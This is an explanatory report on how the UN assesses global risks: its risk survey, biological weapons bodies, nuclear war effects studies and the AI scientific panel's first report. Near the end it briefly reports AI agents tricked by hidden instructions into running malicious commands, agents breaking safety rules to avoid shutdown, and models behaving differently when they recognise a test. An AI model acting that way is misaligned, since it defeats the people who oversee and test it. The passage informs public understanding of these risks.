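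Inaction on climate change ranked first. Biorisks ranked 11th with a score of 32.3, and AI and frontier technologies ranked 17th with 31.0, just behind weapons of mass destruction at 31.1. These differences in score are small, and a slightly different group of respondents could easily have produced a different order.

Respondents ranked 16 other risks as more important than AI, but AI came first on a question about timing. When asked in which period they expected each risk to do significant harm, 42 per cent chose 2025 to 2031 for AI, more than for any other risk. This is why IISD, a research institute, called AI a top risk for those years in its headline. Readers could easily take that to mean that respondents considered AI the greatest danger.

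To measure preparedness, the survey gave each person five randomly chosen risks and asked how well international institutions could identify, reduce and mitigate them, so on average at most about 200 people judged each risk. Respondents thought institutions were better at identifying risks than at reducing them, with average scores of 4.7 and 4.1 out of 7. But AI scored only 4.2 for identification, and only three other risks scored lower. This is modest evidence that people who follow global risks see a need for better assessment of AI.

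The answers about obstacles offer less support for a new assessor. Respondents named weak governance or coordination 1,568 times and lack of political consensus 1,388 times. Inadequate data and information came fifth, with 823 mentions. If the respondents are right, a better assessment would help but leave the largest obstacles in place.

### Has the second edition appeared?

The second edition, which Guterres had promised by December 2026, came out on 15 September and drew on responses from 155 countries. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026) reports that the survey ran from 19 February to 24 April, so respondents answered before the Hugging Face breach. Concern about AI had already risen sharply, according to the United Nations, while climate inaction remained the most important risk overall.

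AI-related risks entered the survey's top ten in Europe and North America, and weapons of mass destruction did so in Central and Southern Asia, sub-Saharan Africa and Oceania, according to UN News in allAfrica (2026). Pandemics and biological threats dropped out of the top ten in every region. The report cautioned that problems that attract less attention often lose funding, so governments could misread the survey as a guide to where they can save money.

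### Why a survey is not an estimate of probability

In the most quoted result of the 2026 survey, 36 per cent of respondents expected the effects of a large-scale war to reach a significant share of humanity within a year. This figure is the share of respondents who held that opinion, not the probability of such a war. If every respondent put the probability at 30 per cent, they might all choose a later date for when they expected war, and the result would be 0 per cent. If they all put it at 60 per cent, the result might be 100 per cent. The survey figure can therefore change a lot when the underlying estimates have changed only a little.

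The ratings from 1 to 7 have a similar problem. "Extremely likely" has no number attached, so one person may use it for a chance of 70 per cent and another for 99 per cent. Without numbers, nobody can check the ratings against later events the way they can check a weather forecaster's percentage chances of rain. Most respondents also rated many subjects outside their own field, so some of their views, such as a banker's on mirror bacteria, are probably second-hand.

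Multiplying likelihood by severity can also understate the risks of destructive technologies. An almost certain but moderate harm, rated 7 for likelihood and 3 for severity, would score 21, the same as an unlikely catastrophe rated 3 for likelihood and 7 for severity. Because the severity scale stops at 7, a war that killed ten million people and one that killed billions could get the same severity rating.

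The categories are also too broad to show much about any one technology. The first edition's definition of AI risk includes inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation, so someone who fears unfair hiring software and someone who fears loss of control would both rate it highly. "Weapons of mass destruction" combines nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons. "Biorisks" covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, and includes animal and plant diseases.

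The UN acknowledges in the 2026 edition, as quoted by Hürriyet Daily News, that "the rankings in this report measure perceptions of risk". In the first edition, it argued that perceptions matter because they influence what people will support. That is a good reason to run the survey. A Secretary-General planning a treaty on pandemics, for example, would want to know that interest in the subject had collapsed.

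But the distinction tends to disappear as the results spread, even in the UN's own news coverage. The UN News story in allAfrica began by saying that large-scale war topped the experts' list of fears, and only later mentioned that they had rated climate inaction as more important. It also reported that war had climbed 16 places. Xinhua explained that this was in the ranking of how soon risks might materialise, but the UN News story did not.

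### Biology: plans for a response, but no scientific body

The UN coordinates its work on biological dangers mainly through the BioRisk Working Group, which Guterres set up in August 2020. The disarmament office (UNODA) and the World Health Organization lead it together. According to UNODA's *About the UN BioRisk Working Group (UN-BRWG)*, in the first phase, up to November 2022, the group surveyed UN bodies about their readiness, wrote guidance on responding to a deliberate biological attack, and tested it with senior officials in a simulated crisis. In the second phase, the group focuses more on deliberate attacks and aims to improve the UN's procedures for responding to them.

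This work is useful because the UN needs to rehearse for an attack, but it assesses the UN's readiness rather than the size of the threat. The group's published account of its work doesn't cover how many people could now make a dangerous pathogen, or whether AI has increased that number.

The Biological Weapons Convention would be a natural place to consider such questions. Its members assess relevant science at a review conference every five years. That is a long interval for a field that changes quickly, and NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) argues that the treaty's future depends on whether the world can match the pace of biological innovation. Members have been negotiating over a scientific advisory mechanism that would help them understand new risks and opportunities in biology and advise them on what to do.

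In July 2025 the United Nations reported that a working group of treaty members was still trying to establish the mechanism. On 7 December 2026 Guterres told the group in Geneva that the treaty still had no permanent body to assess scientific developments, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He also warned that AI could dramatically increase the threat from biological weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026).

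The delay is probably due partly to the treaty's other gaps. Guterres pointed out that it also lacks a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation and any means of verifying compliance. Members are considering a cooperation mechanism alongside the scientific one, and a government that cares mainly about sharing the benefits of biology may be reluctant to approve a scientific body until it gets what it wants. The failure of earlier talks on verification probably contributed too, since it left members still disagreeing about how much outside scrutiny to accept.

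The scope of the task is another difficulty. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that efforts to strengthen the treaty must cover threats to agriculture and military equipment as well as dangers that involve AI. A scientific body with that remit would need plant pathologists and materials scientists in addition to virologists, which would be hard to support under a treaty that has had so few staff. UNIDIR has tried to advance the subject through meetings on scientific advice and practical tools, which Lopez Conte (2026) describes in *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention*.

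Even if members create the mechanism, it will depend on what governments and scientists choose to share. It could still do a lot with published research, such as reviewing the tests of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work and explaining why their results differ.

### Where the gaps are

The table shows which technologies each line of work has covered. The last column lists expert bodies that assess the technology's risks, so it leaves out groups of officials who negotiate rules, such as the one on autonomous weapons. A dash means the technology does not appear in that body's work or that no such body exists.

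No UN panel assesses engineered pathogens, and this gap is the hardest to defend now that AI and nuclear war each have a panel. The AI panel's mandate excludes military matters, so military AI has no panel either. The Secretary-General and the Advisory Board have both discussed military AI, but neither has the staff to test these systems or the authority to access them. Quantum computing is a less direct danger, and its main risk is that it could break the codes that protect military communications and critical infrastructure.

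| Technology | Secretary-General's 2025 science report | Advisory Board exercise | Global Risk Report, first edition | Specialist expert body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Only through related technologies, such as missiles and 3D printing | AI and cyberattacks in nuclear command | Only within "weapons of mass destruction", ranked 16th | UN panel on the effects of nuclear war |
| Engineered pathogens | Possible misuse of AI and biotechnology, and mirror life | Synthetic pathogens and mirror organisms | Only within "biorisks", ranked 11th | — |
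| Loss of control over AI | — | Briefly, under artificial general intelligence | Only within "AI and frontier technologies", ranked 17th | The AI panel |
| Military AI | Current uses and concerns about data | Faster escalation and autonomous weapons | Only within "AI and frontier technologies" | — |
| Quantum computing | Threat to codes | Threat to codes | — | — |

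## What has the UN learned from assessing nuclear war?

The UN has commissioned expert studies of nuclear war since the 1960s, and a new panel is due to report in 2027. The earlier studies suggest that scientists can estimate the effects of a nuclear war without seeing any government's war plans, as long as they say what kind of war they are assuming. They also suggest that governments can easily ignore such estimates.

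### Three studies from the Cold War

In 1966 the General Assembly asked for a report on the effects of nuclear weapons and on what acquiring them would mean for a country's security and economy. Twelve experts, including some from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, finished it in 1967. They worked from public information, such as the damage at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and warned that the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries would make the world less secure. The report was timely because governments were negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Poland's government recalled the study's "significant role" two decades later, in a reply printed in the United Nations' *Climatic effects of nuclear war, including nuclear winter* (1989).

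A second group of experts reported in 1980. Besides the effects of the weapons, they discussed arsenals, technical trends and deterrence, the idea that the threat of retaliation prevents attack. They condemned reliance on deterrence to keep the peace. That was a judgement about policy, so governments that relied on deterrence could dismiss it without disputing any of the science.

The third study examined how nuclear war could cool the climate, a danger scientists had only just noticed. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks realised that smoke from burning cities, forests and oilfields could block sunlight on a large scale. A year later a team that included the astronomer Carl Sagan predicted that northern land areas could cool by as much as 25 to 30°C, and called the result "nuclear winter". The Assembly asked for a compilation of the research and then for a full study. The UN's financial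 crisis of 1986 delayed the full study by a year.

Eleven experts based in eleven countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, wrote the United Nations' *Study on the climatic and other global effects of nuclear war* (1988). Only some had worked on the subject before. They reviewed published research, especially an 882-page assessment by more than 300 scientists from 30 countries. They also held two workshops with outside specialists, including two from Lawrence Livermore, a US laboratory that designs nuclear weapons.

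The group concluded that a major nuclear war would carry a high risk of disrupting the environment worldwide. The direct effects could kill hundreds of millions of people, and the indirect effects, especially hunger, could kill billions, many of them in countries that no bomb had hit. The experts mostly avoided the term "nuclear winter" because most of the planet would not freeze. All eleven signed the report, including scientists from both superpowers, which was especially important during the Cold War because it made the report harder for either side to dismiss as enemy propaganda.

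The Assembly commended the study to all member states in December 1988 and invited their comments. By late September 1989 only Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Egypt, Finland and Poland had replied. None of them had nuclear weapons, and three belonged to the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Czechoslovakia devoted much of its reply to praising Soviet disarmament proposals. Finland's reply was the most useful, because it criticised the science. Finland doubted that anyone could validly predict the global effects and thought the most pessimistic estimates lacked a solid basis, though it accepted that grave effects were probable.

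Finland also saw reason to believe that public discussion of these effects had helped arms talks. It may have, but the discussion was well under way before the UN study, and the superpowers had already agreed in 1987 to scrap their intermediate-range missiles. Egypt suggested that the Secretary-General keep following the research and report anything new. The Assembly did not order another study devoted to the effects of nuclear war until 2024.

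### How burning cities could cool the planet

The 1988 group's most important estimate runs from smoke to temperature. The first step is to work out how much smoke the fires would produce. In simplified form:

smoke = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × smoke per tonne of fuel burned

The group reviewed predictions that fires would produce 100 to 200 million tonnes of smoke. It estimated, with large uncertainties, that rain would wash 30 to 50 per cent of this smoke out of the air in the first few days, leaving between 50 and 140 million tonnes.

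The height the smoke reaches matters as much as the amount. Most of it would at first rise 5 to 10 kilometres. Sunlight would then heat the dark particles, which could lift much of the smoke as high as 30 kilometres, according to recent models of a summer war. That is well inside the stratosphere, the layer above nearly all rain clouds, where particles can stay for years instead of days or weeks.

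Under concentrated smoke, the ground might get only 1 per cent of its normal light for a few days, and less than 20 per cent for a few weeks or more. Within two weeks of a summer war, average temperatures over land in the northern mid-latitudes would fall by 5 to 20°C. They would still be several degrees below normal after the first month, with less rain and weaker monsoons, so harvests would suffer far from the fighting. These figures come from several studies, so 20°C is not a precise estimate of the cooling from 140 million tonnes of smoke.

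The predicted cooling was smaller than Sagan's team had estimated because the models had improved. The team's 1983 model had only one dimension, height, and ignored the moderating influence of the oceans. Later models represented the atmosphere in three dimensions. The group still thought the damage to farming would be just as devastating. Evidence from real fires gave the models some support, since they reproduced well the drop of several degrees in daytime temperatures caused by smoke from forest fires.

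The least certain step is the multiplication at the start. If each of the four factors could be half or double its best guess, the result could be anywhere from a sixteenth to 16 times the best guess. The errors will often partly cancel out, but not always. This uncertainty matters less for a very large war, because once smoke has blocked nearly all the sunlight, more smoke makes little difference. For a smaller war, a difference within that range could determine whether harvests fail.

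### An American committee looks again

The closest national counterpart is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress requested in a defence law for 2021. The National Academies wrote it under a contract with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the US weapons laboratories.

In its first phase, the committee used classified information to evaluate computer models of the particles that nuclear explosions and fires would release. In its second phase, which was public, it reviewed research on the whole sequence from the explosions to their effects on society. Its remit excluded radioactive fallout, which the UN group had covered.

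The committee described four possible wars, involving 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of warheads, far more than a war could involve today. Some had also assumed that a country would use its whole arsenal, but the committee thought it more likely that a country would use about half. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate how much any of the four wars would cool the climate.

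The committee found especially large uncertainties in the fires, their emissions, and how people and economies would respond. Past city fires may be a poor guide to future ones because building materials and fire safety standards have changed. A blast can put out flames, but it can also leave smouldering rubble that starts a larger fire. The 1988 group had asked for better estimates of how much soot would be removed by rain, and 37 years later the committee still called this a major unknown. It recommended that several teams run their models with the same inputs and compare the results, as climate scientists already do.

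*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that scientists largely agree that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the world substantially, but disagree about whether a nuclear war would put that much there. Ross argues that they divide by employer, with university and civilian government scientists predicting severe cooling and scientists at the weapons laboratories doubting it. Ross plainly favours the civilian scientists. The division was less clear in the 1980s. The 1988 UN group listed models at the Livermore and Los Alamos weapons laboratories among those confirming that some places could drop below freezing even in summer.

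The American committee saw classified material, but its answer was no more definite than the UN's. The UN group had relied on public research and published a range for the cooling, but the committee published no range. The committee's caution is understandable given how much it found uncertain, though a government deciding how much grain to store would learn more from a wide range than from no figure.

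### Assessing effects without knowing the plans

A study of effects estimates what would happen if particular weapons exploded over particular places at a particular time of year. A study of plans would require finding out what governments intend to hit and how likely they are to do it. The 1988 group said the environmental risk would be greatest if the weapons struck large cities and industrial centres in the northern summer, and it could say this without knowing whether any government planned such an attack.

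The American committee drew up its four war scenarios in much the same way, using available estimates of national stockpiles and basic assumptions about how armed forces choose targets. Even with full access to one country's plans, it could not have determined the number of explosions, because that also depends on what the enemy does. The table shows roughly where secrecy affects the calculation.

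| Input | What outsiders can know | What governments keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the war | Estimates of national stockpiles | How many warheads a government would use, and when |
| Targets | Where cities and industry are | Which places are on the target list, and how many warheads each would receive |
| Explosions | The basic physics of blast and heat | The planned power and height of each explosion |
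| Fires and smoke | Building materials, vegetation, weather and measurements of soot | Some of the information behind official models of emissions |
| Climate and harvests | Climate and crop models, and observations of past fires and eruptions | Very little |

Secrecy is therefore mostly a problem at the start of the calculation, and outsiders can get around it by modelling several different wars. But a conditional estimate doesn't measure how likely the war is, which is half of what a risk assessment should provide.

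The choice of which wars to study can also mislead. Attacks on city centres would burn far more fuel than attacks on remote missile silos, so a single scenario could make the danger look much larger or smaller than it is. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that, at the launch of the American study, the National Academies urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. That would correct an imbalance in the research. But anyone preparing for a catastrophe still needs to know about the worst cases, so a report should include them and label them clearly.

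If the UN published a full model, a defence ministry could privately run its own secret target list through it and see whether its war plan would ruin its own country's harvests. Some civilian scientists think it could, even if the enemy never fired back, and they call this possibility "self-assured destruction". A government that wants a credible threat to strike first therefore has a reason to dislike research on nuclear war's effects, even when the researchers say nothing about policy.

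This approach would be harder to use for other destructive technologies. The physics of smoke is the same for everyone, and most of it is public. The capabilities of an unreleased AI model are company secrets, so outsiders would struggle even to describe the scenario they were assessing. For pathogens, a detailed account of possible effects could itself help someone cause harm.

### A new panel, and the states that did not want it

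In 2024 Ireland and New Zealand proposed that the UN study nuclear war again. After consulting other governments, they limited the proposed study to physical effects and social consequences "only", according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Joint statement on behalf of Ireland and New Zealand*. The study would therefore exclude deterrence, which the 1980 experts had addressed.

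The UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024), resolution 79/238, created the Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War. The panel has 21 unpaid members, whom the Secretary-General chose after a public call for candidates. The panel must examine effects on the climate, health, farming and the world economy over periods from days to decades, and it may commission new studies, including modelling. The Assembly encouraged states to supply information but did not require them to. It will consider the panel's final report at the session that opens in September 2027.

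The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the proposal on 1 November 2024 by 144 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *In 78 Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 24 Drafts on Nuclear Weapons*. The full Assembly adopted it on 24 December by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it both times. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan abstained. The United States abstained in the committee, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Conclude Annual Disarmament Discussion*, and the UN General Assembly's record lists no American vote in December. China was the only one of the nine nuclear-armed states to vote in favour.

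*New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*, an article by the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will, says that France and Britain reportedly urged other NATO members to vote against the panel. None did, though many abstained. Among the countries that had commented on the 1988 study, only Egypt voted for the new panel. Bulgaria, Finland, Poland and both successors to Czechoslovakia, all now in NATO, abstained. Joining NATO probably explains their abstentions better than any change in the science, although other members, including Germany and Canada, voted in favour.

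In the UK government's *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*, disarmament ambassador David Riley objected that governments had recognised these consequences since 1968 and that a panel could not produce "new" evidence or bring disarmament closer. He also called the panel's objectives ill-defined and complained about the cost. In the Government of India's *India’s Explanation of Vote* (2024), diplomats said they were not yet fully convinced that another study would be worthwhile. They also had doubts about the panel's working methods and wanted it to work by consensus.

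Supporters replied that existing knowledge is incomplete and out of date. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why the World Needs a New UN Study* points out that the world's population has grown and moved since 1988. NTI, which campaigns to reduce nuclear and biological threats, added that the pandemic showed how easily a shock can spread through supply chains. Ireland and New Zealand said that no up-to-date public report brings together the existing studies of single aspects.

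The supporters are right about the evidence. A country that imports its wheat can't work out how long the shortage would last just from knowing that a nuclear war would be terrible. The American committee's long list of unknowns, published less than eight months after Riley spoke, shows how much there is still to learn. The charge of vague objectives is also weak, since the resolution lists the effects, the scales and the periods that the panel must cover.

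Cost is a better objection. The UN was so short of cash that it postponed its full press release about the committee's votes that day. The panel is cheap because its members are volunteers who meet mostly online, but its small budget will limit how much new modelling it can do unless governments or universities contribute. India asked for consensus. The 1988 group showed that experts from rival states can agree, but a strict consensus rule would let any one of the 21 members block a finding.

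### Progress by late 2026

António Guterres appointed the panel's members on 17 July 2025, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War*. They first met that September. Their chair, the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto, addressed the disarmament committee in October, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The panel's work was still under way in November 2026, when Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with weapons, introduced a collection of papers from a Stockholm workshop in *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026). Pugwash saw a parallel need to ensure that such findings reach policymakers.

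Some panel members hold very different views on the subject. Masao Tomonaga, a deputy chair and a doctor who survived the atomic bombing of Nagasaki, said after the first meeting that he hoped to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025). That claim goes well beyond what the 1988 group found, and critics could cite it as proof that the panel had made up its mind before it started.

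The panel also includes Manvendra Dubey, an atmospheric scientist at Los Alamos, as reported in New India Abroad's *Indian origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact*. In 2023 Dubey told the American committee that scientists need to be "very even handed" when discussing the effects of nuclear weapons. Ross treats Dubey's comments as a sign of the laboratories' bias, but having a weapons laboratory scientist on the panel should help its credibility. A nuclear-armed government would find it hard to dismiss an estimate of cooling as the work of campaigners if both Dubey and Tomonaga could sign it.

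## How does the UN's scientific panel on AI work, and what did it first report?

The UN's AI panel consists of 40 experts who review existing research and publish their findings without needing any government's approval. They released their first report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after their appointment. It warns that safeguards are falling behind AI's abilities and acknowledges how little outsiders can check. But much of its evidence comes from the companies that build AI, and the panel's mandate excludes military uses.

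### What resolution 79/325 requires

The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 without a vote. Its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for an annual summary report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning it should help governments decide without telling them what to decide. The panel may also issue thematic briefs when it thinks they are necessary, so it did not need permission to publish one on the Hugging Face breach in September. The resolution does not let the panel demand documents or test a company's models.

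The Secretary-General had to find the members through an open call, which ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. The call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The Inquirer reports that the Trump administration complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN chose the panel.

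The selection criteria were expertise, a mix of disciplines, and a balance of regions and sexes, with "due consideration" for government nominees. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and none could work for the UN. António Guterres recommended 40 people for the 40 seats, which left governments little choice, and the Assembly appointed them all in February 2026. The panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States.

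The members serve three-year terms that all end on 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. The resolution doesn't mention reappointment, so the panel could lose all its experience at once. During the session that opens in September 2027, a few months after the first full annual report is due, the Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel, so it could end before the members' terms do.

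One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada, a computer scientist, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so. The resolution does not specify who reviews these disclosures, whether the public may see them, or what happens when a member has a conflict. Members have also promised, as UN "experts on mission", not to take instructions from any government or other source.

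The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources", which usually means no new money, and invited voluntary contributions. According to the first report, the panel could not have done its work without the help of the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation.

### Independent of whom?

Governments disagreed over how much influence they should have over the panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, writes in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that his side wanted a bigger say in nominating experts and a limited link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance. He says richer countries fervently opposed any channel for government influence. Other delegations might describe their motives differently, but the rules on nominations did change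 between drafts of the resolution.

The table compares the United Nations' June 2025 draft (*Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, 2025) with its 17 July draft and the final text.

| Subject | June draft | July draft | Final resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | Encourages disclosure | Requires disclosure | Requires disclosure |
| Nominations by governments | Due consideration | No mention | Due consideration |
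| Members from one country or employer | No limit | At most two from one employer | At most two from one country or employer |
| Donations | Voluntary | Voluntary and public | Voluntary and public |
| Military AI | Notes that the UN's digital agreement of 2024 covers non-military matters | Excludes it from the panel's activities | Excludes it from the panel's activities |

Developing countries thus kept a modest role for governments in nominations but did not get a body through which governments could guide the panel. The IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart each have a plenary, an assembly of all member states that sets the rules of procedure. The AI panel has to write its own rules, which lets it work quickly, but no outside body has settled how it should choose evidence, review drafts or handle disagreement.

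Keeping companies at a distance was much less controversial. Industry funds a large share of AI research, and Oweke says this skews the research towards commercial uses and away from AI's effects on society.

Governments also wanted to protect the panel from the UN itself. Oweke describes UN agencies competing for mandates and for shrinking donations, sometimes by lobbying governments or giving them self-serving advice. Governments therefore wanted the UN to provide only administrative help. They did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat alone, and asked for staff from across the UN system.

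In practice, that office coordinates the secretariat, with help from ITU, UNESCO and others. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. The three people who helped with drafting came from the United Nations University and answered to the panel on matters of content. These are sensible protections, but the office still has its own policies to promote. The office's head, Amandeep Singh Gill, called some of the report's conclusions "independently verified" in a press release from the United Nations (2026), although the panel had reviewed other people's research and did no testing itself.

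### Members with jobs at technology companies

Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at US technology companies. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page shows that Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads AI research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce as well as a professor at Stanford. Oweke doubts that the panel can avoid undue industry influence, and notes that some of these companies have faced accusations of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research. Some members have ties to companies outside the US. Andrei Neznamov, for example, is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, which develops AI models.

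The UN's closest response to concerns about conflicts of interest is that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests. There is also a practical case for including people who build advanced models. They know things that academics do not, and four members out of 40 cannot outvote the rest. None of the 40 lists a post at OpenAI or Anthropic.

But a disclosure that only the UN can read does little to reassure anyone else. In its discussion of open-source AI, the report calls Meta's Llama models "powerful" and lists Sberbank's GigaChat among notable regional projects. Both mentions may be fair, but readers cannot tell whether Nickel or Neznamov was involved in writing them.

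In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) call for panel members to declare their interests fully and publicly, and for a committee that can tell a member to stay out of a discussion. They note that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a committee review them. They stress that the lack of published declarations is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. Dignum herself served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

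The European Union (EU) is stricter about conflicts of interest on its own scientific panel on AI. The European Commission publishes the experts' declarations of interest, and under an EU regulation (European Union, 2025) the experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems. That rule would probably have excluded all four company employees on the UN panel.

The panel's funding has also drawn criticism. Tucker and colleagues object that the report omits the amounts and conditions of the donations, and find it awkward that a panel concerned about concentrated power depends on three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) is less critical, describing such funding as common in international work and arguing that rich countries have a greater responsibility to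 pay.

*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on 25 September that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. This does not show that a donor changed any finding, but the UN could easily address much of the suspicion by publishing the members' declarations and the size and terms of each donation.

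### Forty authors and six weeks

The panel met in person for three days and held more than 60 meetings online. At the launch, in a briefing transcribed by the United Nations, Ressa said that the members had written the report in about a month and a half, using figures up to May. The report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) has 58 pages and cites 386 sources. It also covers AI's benefits, such as a programme in India that has screened more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes.

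The haste led to some slips that a longer review would probably have caught. The executive summary says that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945, but a later chapter gives the starting year as 1940 and specifies that the figure is for the United States. Neither slip affects the main conclusions.

The report expresses a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Ressa went further at the launch, calling it "the minimum we all agree on". She said that with 40 authors "you build toward the center", because the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. If she is right, the report probably understates what the panel's more worried members believe. It may also leave out the doubts of the less worried ones.

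Tucker and colleagues see this smoothing as a failure, since the panel says its job is to document disagreement as well as consensus. The criticism is fair, because a government would learn more from knowing that, say, 30 of the 40 members expected a serious loss of control within five years than from a sentence that all 40 could accept. The panel describes disagreement among economists, whose forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of ten, but not disagreement about loss of control.

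Tucker and colleagues are less convincing when they object that catastrophic risk draws attention away from existing harms, because only one of the report's eight main themes is mostly about autonomous agents. Others deal with inequality between countries, misinformation and human rights, including the sexual abuse of children with AI-generated images.

### A dispute over the definition of AI

The panel broadly defines AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". They use the information they receive to determine what to produce, such as a prediction, text or an action. Modern systems "learn from experience represented by data".

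Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that this wording leaves out the people who build the systems. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023, and the EU restored the second in its AI law a year later. The panel's version mentions neither design nor objectives. Salvaggio also thinks that treating data as "experience" makes software sound like a person. Governments could, in Salvaggio's view, repeat these problems in their policies.

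The criticism matters most when something goes wrong. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, an investigator should ask who gave it the tools and who decided the tests were good enough. A definition that starts with machines that perceive and act encourages people to ask only why the machine did it.

But Salvaggio's title overstates the problem. As he acknowledges, the report says that harm comes mainly from decisions about design and deployment. It also says that private firms make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. And the panel has good reason not to define AI by objectives that humans have set, because one danger is that a system will pursue goals nobody intended. The panel could answer most of the objection by describing AI as systems that people design and train.

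Salvaggio also traces the wording to Bengio's concern about existential risk, and argues that such warnings give AI companies free advertising. They may well do that, but it doesn't affect whether the warnings are true.

### Malicious use and loss of control

The panel's strongest evidence of possible misuse concerns hacking. In tests in the spring of 2026, an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine with two packets of data. On a standard test of whether AI agents can reproduce known flaws in real software, the best score rose from 22.6 per cent to 83.1 per cent in a year. Defenders can use the same skill. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The panel calls this a 1,000 per cent surge, but its figures imply an increase of about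 1,300 to 2,000 per cent.

By mid-November, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and says that attackers still exploit only about 1.4 per cent of the flaws. Because that share has held steady while the total has doubled, attackers are exploiting about twice as many flaws as in 2025.

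AI agents can also be targets. In some tests, attackers hid instructions in material that coding agents would read, which tricked the agents into running malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts. That is the highest rate on record, so it is a poor guide to how often a typical attack would succeed.

On loss of control, the panel reports that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions. Some agents have broken safety rules in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. Testing is also becoming less reliable because some models can recognise a test and may behave differently during it, so an unsafe model could pass. The panel concludes that current oversight cannot reliably detect a model that is hiding its abilities or intentions.

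The panel also worries that AI is speeding up its own development. On one set of AI research tasks, AI agents beat human researchers at work lasting up to two hours but did worse at eight-hour tasks. The panel cites reports that AI developers use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code. At Anthropic, a leading AI company, Claude wrote over 90 per cent of code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

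Figures like these date quickly. The panel cites a study in which the length of the software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become three to eight times as long between May 2026, when the panel's figures end, and May 2027, when its next annual report is due. The panel's figure for mathematics has also dated. It reported a best score of 88 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of hard problems with known answers. By October an internal Anthropic model had produced a proof refuting two long-standing assumptions in computer science, published in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026).

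The July report's clearest cases of loss of control came from laboratory experiments, but the evidence now also includes a breach of systems at a real company, Hugging Face.

### Who has the computing power?

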